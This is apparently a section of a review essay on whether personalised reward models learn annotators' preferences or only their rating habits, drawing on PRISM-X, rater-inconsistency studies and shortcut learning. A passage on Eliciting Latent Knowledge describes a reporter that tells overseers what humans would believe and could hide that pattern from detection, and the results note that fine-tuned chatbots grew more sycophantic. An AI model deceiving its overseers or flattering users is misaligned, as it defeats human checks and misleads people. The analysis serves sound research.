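The untuned chatbot was Llama 3.1 8B, and the pooled and personalised ones were versions of it. For the prompted chatbot, Kirk and colleagues randomly varied the model's size (8 or 70 billion parameters) and the description. Some descriptions listed only the participant's demographics. Others added the participant's own statement of how an AI system should behave and a profile that GPT-4o had written from their past conversations and choices.

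The researchers trained the pooled chatbot with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model and uses the same loss as CAPO, the method for imitating annotators.

The personalised chatbot also received an embedding for each participant, a block of ten vectors placed in front of the prompt as if they were ten extra words. For participant h, the embedding is a weighted sum of ten components:

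e_h = w_h1 · V_1 + w_h2 · V_2 + … + w_h10 · V_10

As in LoRe's reward models, everyone shares the components V and only the weights w are personal. Half of the training loss for each comparison used the participant's embedding, and half used a generic one for unknown users.

All 530 judges had rated responses in 2023, and those ratings had been used to train the embeddings. For each judge, the personalised chatbot used the embedding linked to that person's PRISM ID. The pooled chatbot had also been trained on the judges' ratings, so the experiment doesn't show how well either chatbot would suit people whose ratings weren't in the training data.

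Each participant completed four rounds, three on the same kinds of subject as the original study and a fourth on emotional wellbeing. In each round, participants wrote an opening message, picked a favourite from the four chatbots' replies, then continued all four conversations side by side for at least two minutes. Afterwards they ranked the chatbots, rated them from 0 to 100 and stated how much they would pay for each. The 8,473 conversations yielded 67,821 judgements.

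### A narrow lead over the pooled chatbot

The table gives the estimated probability that a participant ranks one chatbot above another. It leaves out rounds with technical errors.

| Comparison | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised over untuned | 59% | 57–60% |
| Pooled over untuned | 58% | 56–60% |
| Personalised over prompted | 65% | 63–67% |
| Pooled over prompted | 64% | 62–66% |
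| Prompted over untuned | 43% | 41–45% |
| Personalised over pooled | 51% | 49–53% |

Both fine-tuned chatbots clearly beat the others, but the personalised one won 51% of the time against the pooled one, which is indistinguishable from a tie. The personalised chatbot did slightly better on opening replies, where participants chose it 31.8% of the time, compared with 28.5% for the pooled chatbot, 22.0% for the untuned one and 17.7% for the prompted one. Its lead over the pooled chatbot was borderline significant (p = 0.045, or 0.054 after correction for multiple tests).

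On the 100-point scale, participants rated the personalised chatbot 5.8 points above the untuned one, and the pooled chatbot, which was trained on everyone's ratings, 4.3 points above it. Pooled training therefore achieved about three quarters of the improvement seen with personalised training. The 1.5-point difference between the two was statistically significant, with a standard error of 0.7.

Even that small lead depends on how the analysis treats technical errors. In nearly 7% of conversations, participants saw an error message instead of a reply, most often with the pooled chatbot. The 1.5-point lead is statistically adjusted for these errors. When Kirk and colleagues instead removed the affected conversations, the lead shrank to 0.9 points. It was 0.7 when they removed every round with an error and 0.4 when they removed every participant who had seen one. With standard errors of about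 0.7, none of these three leads would be significant. The advantage on opening replies was less sensitive to the treatment of errors. The odds of choosing the personalised chatbot were at least 11% higher than for the pooled one under every treatment.

Length explains part of the fine-tuned chatbots' success. Their opening replies averaged 355 characters, against 306 for the untuned chatbot and 262 for the prompted one, and each extra 100 characters multiplied a reply's odds of being the favourite by 1.57. The personalised chatbot still had an advantage over the untuned one after adjustment for length, and Kirk and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the embeddings capture individual preferences beyond verbosity. But the personalised chatbot had also learned from everyone else's ratings, so the pooled chatbot is the better comparison. After the adjustment, the personalised chatbot's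 odds of giving the favourite opening reply were 1.14 times the untuned chatbot's, and the pooled chatbot's were 1.02 times. For coming first in the final ranking, both chatbots' odds were 1.19 times the untuned chatbot's.

No participant talked to a chatbot that used someone else's embedding. Even a reliable advantage for the personalised chatbot might therefore not come from fitting the right person, because that chatbot also had extra parameters and a different training objective. Replacing the embedding with a random participant's would test whether the fit matters.

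Participants also picked the opening reply that felt most personalised to them, and in 79.4% of rounds it was the one they liked best. Compared with the untuned chatbot, the odds of being picked as most personalised were 1.62 times as high for the personalised chatbot and 1.51 times as high for the pooled one, and the difference between those two was not significant. A chatbot with no information about its user can therefore seem almost as personal as one tuned to that user.

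Much of what the chatbots learned from fine-tuning was probably a taste that most participants shared. An automated grader scored the fine-tuned chatbots as more specific, more sycophantic and more inclined to act like a friend. Participants rated conversations higher when they showed more of each trait, even after an adjustment for length.

### Why describing the person did not help

Participants preferred a chatbot with no information about them to the richer version of the prompted chatbot, even though that version had a profile based on the same kind of choices that trained the embeddings. The prompted chatbot's short replies accounted for much of this preference. After adjustment for length, the prompted chatbot was about as likely as the untuned one to be the favourite, though its ratings were still two points lower.

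The richer profile did no better than demographics alone, and participants rated the 70-billion-parameter version six points below the smaller one. Kirk and colleagues caution that they used fairly small models and had not optimised the prompts. The result may not apply to stronger chatbots, which could make better use of a description.

### Simulated participants

Kirk and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant. It received the person's demographics and their descriptions of their values and of how AI should behave. In one version, it read the participant's real conversations and ranked the four chatbots. In the other, it held its own conversations on the same subjects before ranking the chatbots.

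The table compares these rankings with the real participants' rankings. Kendall's τ is the share of chatbot pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in the opposite order, so identical rankings score 1 and random ones would average 0.

| Source of the ranking | Same favourite | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 25% | 0 |
| GPT-4o after its own conversations | 32.3% | 0.11 |
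| GPT-4o after reading the participant's conversations | 40.1% | 0.22 |
| The participant's own 0–100 ratings | 68.8% | 0.57 |

GPT-4o was much better at estimating each chatbot's overall popularity. Its estimates correlated with actual popularity at 0.98 or higher, because errors about individuals partly cancel out in an average. But the version that read the real conversations ranked the pooled chatbot above the personalised one. Simulated users can therefore detect a large difference between chatbots but still predict poorly whether one suits a particular person.

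Some of GPT-4o's errors were unrelated to the participants. When it held its own conversations, it ranked the first chatbot in its input best 44.9% of the time and the last one 7.2%, although the order was random. In these conversations it also favoured general policy debates, such as universal basic income, and hardly raised some subjects that real people did, including abortion and immigration to the UK.

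The last row of the table, the human self-consistency baseline, compares two answers that the same person gave about the same conversations in one sitting. The favourite differed in almost a third of cases. The two questions had different formats, and equal ratings may account for some mismatches. Still, if people contradict themselves within one sitting, some of their answers may not reflect a lasting preference that a model could learn.

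### Measuring how often raters contradict themselves

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, measured inconsistency in PRISM and in the harm ratings of PluriHarms. They used text embeddings to find pairs of similar prompts that the same person had scored, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the two scores were at least 15 points apart on the 100-point scale.

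| Dataset | Similar pairs | Inconsistent pairs | Inconsistent share for the median rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 683 | 136 (20%) | 56% |
| PluriHarms | 673 | 240 (36%) | 37% |

These figures probably overstate the problem. In 71 of PRISM's 136 inconsistent pairs, the responses were not identical, so the rater may have had a good reason to score them differently. The PluriHarms figure covers seven pairs of prompts, four of which differ in ways that should affect the score. In one pair, for instance, one prompt asks for a more graphic description of animal abuse than the other. By the researchers' more detailed classification, the rater correctly gave the worse prompt a clearly higher score in about 106 of the 240 inconsistent cases.

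The three PluriHarms pairs with equivalent meanings are a better test. In those pairs, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave the maximum harm score to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and zero to the same request in different words.

The most direct evidence is the 44 cases in PRISM where a person gave the same response very different scores. One participant rated a chatbot's polite reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that 25 of these cases reflected no real preference. They attributed another 14 to preferences that people construct on the spot. For example, a participant gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps seeing it as balanced the first time and evasive the second.

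These classifications rest on the researchers' reading of the content. Some of the gaps might also come from how PRISM collected scores. Participants scored several responses side by side, so the same greeting could score high next to poor replies and low next to better ones. A person's order of preference might then be stable even though their scores weren't.

### Removing inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues also gave each PluriHarms rater an inconsistency ratio. The more consistent half rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues describe the 13.2 points as the shift in mean ratings from this filtering, but removing one of two equal halves would move the overall mean by only about 6.6 points.

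Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is biased towards leniency and so does not average out. But the scale could produce some of this pattern. Someone who scores nearly every dangerous request 95 or 100 can hardly produce a 15-point gap, while someone who uses the middle of the scale can. Some of the "consistent" raters may therefore be people with a stable habit of scoring high, similar to the rater offsets in PRISM. Removing everyone else would give that habit more influence without necessarily improving the judgements. The researchers say it is still unknown whether filtering improves a reward model.

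In the same study, demographic, ideological, psychological and behavioural variables explained little or none of the variation in raters' inconsistency, so a developer couldn't use a questionnaire to screen out inconsistent raters. Adding these variables to the statistical model also left the differences between people almost unchanged. Some people may be reliably more erratic than others for reasons these traits don't capture. A reward model that receives rater IDs could learn this from the ratings by fitting a shallow slope for erratic raters, but that wouldn't raise its pairwise accuracy.

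### Unstable preferences and stable habits

A person can have unstable preferences but stable response habits. For example, a rater might change their mind daily about which political answers they prefer but always give scores between 60 and 80. A model given the rater's ID can learn that range and predict the scores fairly accurately, but it can't learn which political answer the rater will prefer tomorrow.

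Many preferences are only partly stable. Suppose a rater chooses response A over response B 75% of the time, at random. If asked twice, the rater will give the same answer 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²). A model that has learned everything about the rater will always predict A and be right 75% of the time. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such a weak preference can still be worth training on, but they object to treating it the same way as an answer with no preference behind it.

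Contradictory answers to reworded prompts are harder to interpret, because each person rated each wording only once. The reactor scores of 100 and 0 might be random, or the rater might react strongly to certain words every time they appear. A model could learn a consistent reaction to words, even though that reaction reveals little about what the person considers harmful. Having each person rate each wording twice would distinguish the two explanations.

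Consistent responses don't necessarily reflect the preference the researchers meant to measure. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative". That rater would pass any consistency test, and a model would learn the misreading as if it were the person's taste. The VariErr annotators' explanation habits were also stable enough to learn, whether they came from reasoning or from wording. A model can learn whatever recurs in a person's data, and a habit unrelated to values may recur more reliably than an opinion.

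In PRISM-X, 92% of participants agreed that their 2023 statements about how AI should behave still represented their preferences, though 47% made at least a small edit when invited to. The experiment did not ask participants to rescore any of the responses they had scored in 2023, so it doesn't show whether their choices were as stable as their stated preferences. The personalised chatbot's small lead could mean that people mostly share the same tastes, that six conversations are too few to learn how one person's tastes differ, or that many of the choices in those conversations were unstable.

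### The rater's state

Some influences on raters last longer than a momentary slip but are not permanent. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) proposes that sustained stress or distress during annotation may change which responses raters prefer. For example, the strain of labelling disturbing material for weeks might affect how workers later compare chatbot responses.

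If the same working conditions affect many raters in the same direction, pooling their comparisons won't remove the effect. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk express this as an average over raters' states, much as the mixture formula for annotators averages over their identities. A personalised model could learn a temporary state as if it were a personal trait. If all of a person's ratings come from one stressful week, the model can't separate the effects of that week from the person's lasting preferences.

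This is still a hypothesis. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer testable predictions, a procedure for auditing models and a plan for a pilot study, but no results. They also note that most public evidence of strain among annotators comes from content moderation and safety labelling, and that little of it concerns people who compare chatbot responses. Researchers could test the central claim by having the same people judge the same responses under different working conditions. Some of those people would also need to repeat the task under unchanged conditions, to measure how much their judgments ordinarily vary.

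## Fitting an artefact or modelling a person: the cases compared

A person's ratings can be predictable because of a lasting opinion, a stressful week or a habit of keeping the slider near the top. Accurate prediction therefore doesn't show whether a model has learned a single number for that person or something close to their beliefs.

### Five levels of modelling a person

Suppose an annotator called Ana labels comments on a web forum as offensive or not. The table lists what a model could learn about her, from weakest to strongest.

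| Level | What the model can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Tell whose work an example is | It picks out Ana's explanations from other people's |
| Response habits | Predict how often a person uses each label, or how they use a scale | Ana calls 80% of comments offensive |
| New content | Predict a person's response to a new item from what the item says | Ana objects to swearing but not to insults about religion |
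| Transfer | Apply this knowledge to a different task | Ana will prefer a chatbot that doesn't swear |
| Reasons | Represent the beliefs behind the responses | Ana objects to swearing because children read the forum |

A model can reach one level without reaching the level below it. For example, if the input contains Ana's ID, the model doesn't have to recognise her. Conversely, Geva and colleagues trained a BERT model to recognise writers but not to answer their questions.

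Response habits contribute the part of a label's score that depends only on the person. To predict that Ana will object to one comment and not another, when most people would do the opposite, a model also needs the part that depends on the person and the text together.

If Ana moves to a forum for adults, her reason for objecting to swearing no longer applies. A model that has learned her reason would predict that she stops objecting, but one that has only linked Ana and swearing to the label "offensive" would keep predicting that label.

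### Where each case stands

The next table gives the highest level that each experiment provides evidence for. A result counts as "new content" only if label frequencies and use of the scale can't explain it.

| Case | What the model received | What it predicted | Strongest level shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geva and colleagues, recognition | A question or sentence pair | Its writer | Recognition |
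| Geva and colleagues, ID added | The same, with the writer's ID | The correct answer | New content, with small gains |
| Geva and colleagues, moved examples | Some of a writer's questions, during training | Answers to the writer's other questions | New content, perhaps without telling the writer apart |
| *Adversarial NLI* | Sentence pairs | The relation between the sentences | None; about four points lower on unseen writers |
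| Yang and colleagues | Sentences that students had labelled | The names that experts marked | None |
| Zhang, Xu and colleagues | A sentence and the annotator's vector | The names that annotator marked | Response habits |
| Deng and colleagues | A text and the annotator's vector | That person's label | Response habits, and possibly new content |
| Orlikowski and colleagues, ID | A text and the annotator's ID | That person's rating | Response habits |
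| Orlikowski and colleagues, demographics | A text and the annotator's profile | That person's rating | Response habits, mostly for people with unique profiles |
| Fleisig and colleagues | A text, demographics and survey answers | That person's rating | Response habits, if the answers work as an ID |
| Chen and colleagues, classifiers | 50 answers from one person | Which of four annotators gave them | Recognition |
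| Chen and colleagues, adapters | One person's labels and explanations | The same person's answer to a new item | Response habits, including wording |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Prompts and responses | The labellers' choices | None; about three points lower on unseen labellers |
| Verhoeven and colleagues | Prompts and responses | The raters' choices | None; memory of a pair and knowledge of its rater are mixed |
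| *PEBS* | Rewards and some of a rater's scores | The rater's other scores | Response habits |
| Barreto and colleagues | Ten choices by a simulated rater | The simulated rater's other choices | New content, for simulated raters |
| Bose and colleagues | A few choices by a real rater | The rater's other choices | New content, unless the weights reflect what people ask about |
| Ryan and colleagues | A persona and past choices | The user's other choices | New content for a prompted judge; no clear gain for a trained model |
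| *P-GenRM*, test with o3 | The rater's statements and a persona | The rater's choices | New content, probably |
| Kirk and colleagues | An embedding learned from a person's ratings | Replies that the person would like | None established beyond pooled training |

The size of a gain doesn't reliably show whether a model has fitted an artefact or modelled a person. BERT's large gain on the Sentiment dataset could come almost entirely from each annotator's label frequencies, whereas o3's much smaller gain suggests that it modelled individual taste.

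No experiment establishes transfer. PRISM-X comes closest, because it used ratings of other chatbots' responses to train a chatbot that wrote its own responses. It also included conversations about emotional wellbeing, a topic absent from the 2023 study. Kirk and colleagues found no significant difference between topics in how strongly participants preferred the fine-tuned chatbots to the untuned one. But the pooled chatbot had most of the same advantage, so mainly shared preferences carried over to the new topic.

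The VariErr explanations are the best material for studying annotators' reasons. Chew and colleagues argue that they capture annotators' reasoning during labelling, not a justification they came up with later. An example from Chen and colleagues suggests that a model can sometimes reproduce such reasoning. The premise calls a man "a bad lot", and the hypothesis calls him dishonest. The annotator wrote that bad people can be either honest or dishonest. The ordinary adapter explained that the man could also be a good person, which misses the point, while the adapter with CAPO wrote that he could be honest or dishonest.

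That single example was chosen to illustrate the method, and an adapter could produce it by reusing a phrasing the annotator favours. Chen and colleagues say that their group classifier measures a mixture of how people interpret items and how they write, not a pure "reasoning style". They also decline to attribute the differences between annotators to psychological traits.

### The same gain from a lookup and from a rule

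An invented example shows why a gain from an annotator's ID isn't enough to identify the cause of that gain. Ana and another annotator, Ben, label the same forum comments. Half the comments contain swearing and the other half insult a religion. The table gives the share each person calls offensive in two possible situations.

| Situation | Ana, swearing | Ana, religion | Ben, swearing | Ben, religion |
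|---|---|---|---|---|
| They differ in strictness | 80% | 80% | 20% | 20% |
| They differ in taste | 80% | 20% | 20% | 80% |

In both situations, half of the labels on each kind of comment are "offensive", so a model that sees only the text is right 50% of the time. A model that also sees the annotator's ID can be right 80% of the time. To do so, it only has to learn each annotator's usual label if Ana and Ben differ in strictness, but it has to combine the ID with the comment's content if they differ in taste.

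| What the model receives | Accuracy if they differ in strictness | Accuracy if they differ in taste |
|---|---|---|
| The text | 50% | 50% |
| The person's label frequencies | 80% | 50% |
| The text and the ID | 80% | 80% |

The training loss doesn't distinguish the situations either, because adding the ID lowers the best possible average log-loss from 0.69 to 0.50 in both. Testing on a new annotator, Cleo, also doesn't distinguish them. If Cleo is equally likely to resemble Ana or Ben and the model has none of Cleo's labels, its expected accuracy is 50% in both.

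The useful comparison is with the model in the middle row, which receives label frequencies and no text. Orlikowski and colleagues didn't include it, so their large gain from annotator IDs could come from the annotators' strictness, their taste or both.

### Why copying a person can lower the loss

The argument that training leads towards a model of the annotator starts from this fall in the loss. Geva and colleagues reasoned that if an annotator's ID improves predictions, "there is incentive for the model to capture this information" from the text when the ID is missing.

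The same reasoning applies to people's mistakes. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imaginary AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor works out what the vault's camera will show, and its reporter answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People provide the reporter's training data by watching videos and answering the questions themselves.

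Two different reporters could fit this data. A "direct translator" translates the predictor's information about the vault into human terms. A "human simulator" predicts what a person would conclude from the video and gives that answer, even if a thief has tampered with the camera. As long as people answer correctly, both reporters have the same loss. But if people get 20 of 1,000 answers wrong, the direct translator disagrees with those 20 labels and the human simulator with none, so the human simulator has the lower loss.

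Christiano and colleagues write about human judgement in general, not about differences between annotators. If annotators make different mistakes, a model could lower its loss further by inferring who gave each label, as in the mixture formula.

A human simulator would fit the data, but the argument doesn't show that training would produce one. Christiano and colleagues say it isn't obvious which reporter training by gradient descent would find. A simpler rule could also copy the mistakes without simulating anyone. If people made all 20 mistakes by overlooking an empty pedestal in dim light, a reporter could match every label by answering "yes" whenever the light is dim and translating directly the rest of the time.

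Simplicity probably favours such rules in annotation. Christiano and colleagues argue that a human simulator may be simpler than a direct translator when the system's model of the world is much more detailed than a person's, because the translator has to handle all that detail. But a rule like "the longest option is usually correct" can take far less to represent than the beliefs and working methods of the annotator who writes that way.

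Their report also contains an idea for detecting a human simulator. Suppose the predictor has learned that a certain kind of plan often leads to tampering with the camera, but people notice only that such plans often make the diamond look safe. They would treat tampering and real safety as competing explanations, so a human simulator would give each a probability of about 25% but only 0.5% to both together. A direct translator would treat the two as independent, which at 25% each would make the probability of both about 6%.

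This pattern follows from a gap in people's knowledge and appears in answers to questions that nobody labelled. A similar test could look for annotators' beliefs in a model. Researchers would identify a false belief held by an annotator, then check whether the model makes the resulting mistakes on items unlike its training data. None of the experiments in the table did this. Even a positive result might need further checks, since Christiano and colleagues describe how a reporter could learn to disguise the pattern if training penalised it.

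### Regular errors

Eliezer Yudkowsky made a related argument in *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons he expects advanced AI to be lethal, published in 2022 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded. He describes human raters' errors as "regular, compactly describable, predictable", so the best predictor of their answers must also predict their errors. He concludes that this predictor has to be a psychological concept, not just a description of what people want.

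The experiments support the claim that raters' habits are regular. In *PEBS*, Raj used PRISM participants' earlier scores to predict their later ones, and the error still fell by 7.55%, nearly as much as when he split the scores at random. About five scores from a person were enough for the method to improve on a single line fitted to everyone's scores, but with only three it made predictions worse.

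But if an error can be described compactly, a model can also fit it compactly. A model can predict that a rater scores ten points above average by using one number, without modelling the rater's psychology. Most raters also share many regular errors, such as overrating long answers, and a model can learn those without distinguishing between raters.

In the same list, Yudkowsky also argues that training on an exact loss function doesn't create an explicit representation of that function inside the model. By the same logic, training on Ana's labels needn't create a representation of Ana, so good predictions of her labels are weaker evidence that the model represents her. This is compatible with his earlier point, which concerns the best possible predictor rather than the one training actually finds.

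Explanations give a model more to learn from than labels do, but Yudkowsky doubts that they are enough. He argues that words reveal only part of human thought, and that a system trained to imitate them would have to be powerful enough to work out the people behind them. The small adapters that Chen and colleagues trained on about 300 answers matched labels no better than another annotator would have, but this is only weak evidence that a much stronger model would fail too.

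### Shortcuts

The argument for artefact fitting draws on research into shortcut learning. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a rule that works on test data resembling the training data but fails under different conditions. In one example, a system detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and combined this with the hospital's pneumonia rate to make fairly good predictions without learning much about the disease.

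An annotator's ID can work like the metal token, with the annotator's label frequencies corresponding to the hospital's rate of pneumonia. The demographic profiles that worked as IDs fit this comparison, as do the cases where the gains from IDs disappeared on new people. Orlikowski and colleagues concluded that a model can learn how identifiable people label without learning what governs their behaviour.

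Geirhos and colleagues also explain why ordinary test sets can't reveal a shortcut. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars always appeared in the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the other two corners. The network learned the locations and ignored the shapes, but it was still accurate on similar pictures. The problem appeared only when the researchers moved the shapes. An instance split has the same weakness for annotators, because the same person's habits appear in both the training and test data.

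They recommend a rule adapted from the psychologist Lloyd Morgan, who in 1903 advised against explaining animal behaviour by higher mental processes when simpler ones would do. In machine learning, this means not crediting a model with a high-level ability if a shortcut can adequately explain the result. The rule clearly applies to the PRISM scores, where an offset accounts for most of the improvement. An offset can't explain the o3 result, so taste remains a possible explanation there.

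This is advice about what to assume, and it doesn't show what a model actually does. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to distinguish colours in a maze but were really smelling the paint. When the experimenters controlled for smell, the rats could no longer tell the colours apart. The equivalent test for a model trained on annotators' data is to remove the suspected shortcut, as Raj did by shuffling the rewards, or to substitute another person's information.

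Some shortcuts involve no particular person. Verhoeven and colleagues found that their reward models relied too heavily on differences in simple features when scoring unseen pairs, and concluded that such models can't yet judge quality when the better response depends on context. *DynaCF* (2026) tries to reduce this problem by changing surface cues in the training examples while keeping the main content of the preferred response. Editing a rater's prompts in the same way could show whether a reward model uses the prompts' style to predict which response the rater will prefer.

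### What new people and new items can show

The loss of accuracy on unseen people is weaker evidence for shortcuts than it seems. Someone who has known Ana for years could predict her labels well but not Cleo's, and that wouldn't mean they don't know Ana. Geirhos and colleagues say that a good test under new conditions needs a well-defined intended solution. Predicting Cleo's taste from an unfamiliar ID has no such solution, because the input contains no information about her taste.

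The test is more informative when the input contains the information needed for a correct prediction. A science question has a correct answer whoever wrote it, so a model that has learned the subject should be able to handle a new writer's questions. The drops on OpenBookQA suggest that BERT was relying partly on the habits of the writers in its training data, unless the new writers' questions were harder. Demographic profiles are an intermediate case, because their failure on new people could mean either that demographic groups label alike or that the model didn't learn how they differ.

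Success on new items is also limited evidence. It rules out simple memorisation of a person's answers, but a model can have some success on new comments just by learning how often Ana uses each label. Even if the model has learned that she objects to swearing, it may not have learned why. To learn that, it would need examples in which different reasons lead to different labels, such as swearing on a forum for adults.

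Partial convergence and artefact fitting can therefore both be true of much of the evidence. A table of how often Ana uses each label is a model of Ana, though a very limited one, and it can also be a shortcut. An OpenBookQA writer's habit is an artefact if the aim is to answer science questions, but it is also a fact about the writer that helps predict that person's work. The two accounts differ on how a model would behave on a new task or in new circumstances, which the experiments hardly tested.

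### When a habit counts as an error

Geirhos and colleagues note that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder". For the pneumonia detector, almost everyone would agree that the hospital shouldn't decide the diagnosis. For human preferences, the intended solution depends on why developers are asking people in the first place. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, describes three roles that annotators can have:

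- **Extension:** They judge as the system's designers would, in cases the designers have no time to judge themselves.
- **Evidence:** They provide information about a fact, or about what a community believes or prefers.
- **Authority:** They help to decide how the system should behave, as members of a representative group.

Suppose a chatbot's designers don't mind swearing but Ana, an annotator, does. If her job is to judge responses as they would, or to check facts, her objection is an error, and a reward model that learns it has fitted an artefact. If she is providing evidence about a community's preferences, her objection is part of the information the designers want. If she has authority as part of a representative group, the designers have a reason to act on her objection even though they disagree with it.

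OpenAI's screening of InstructGPT labellers fits the extension role because it favoured people who ranked responses as the researchers did. By that standard, the three points of accuracy that didn't carry over to new labellers were probably unwanted. PRISM, by contrast, recruited people from many countries to study how their preferences differ.

A rater offset in PRISM is hard to count as a preference in any of these roles. A high offset in harm ratings could reflect a real opinion, such as a wish for the chatbot to refuse more often.
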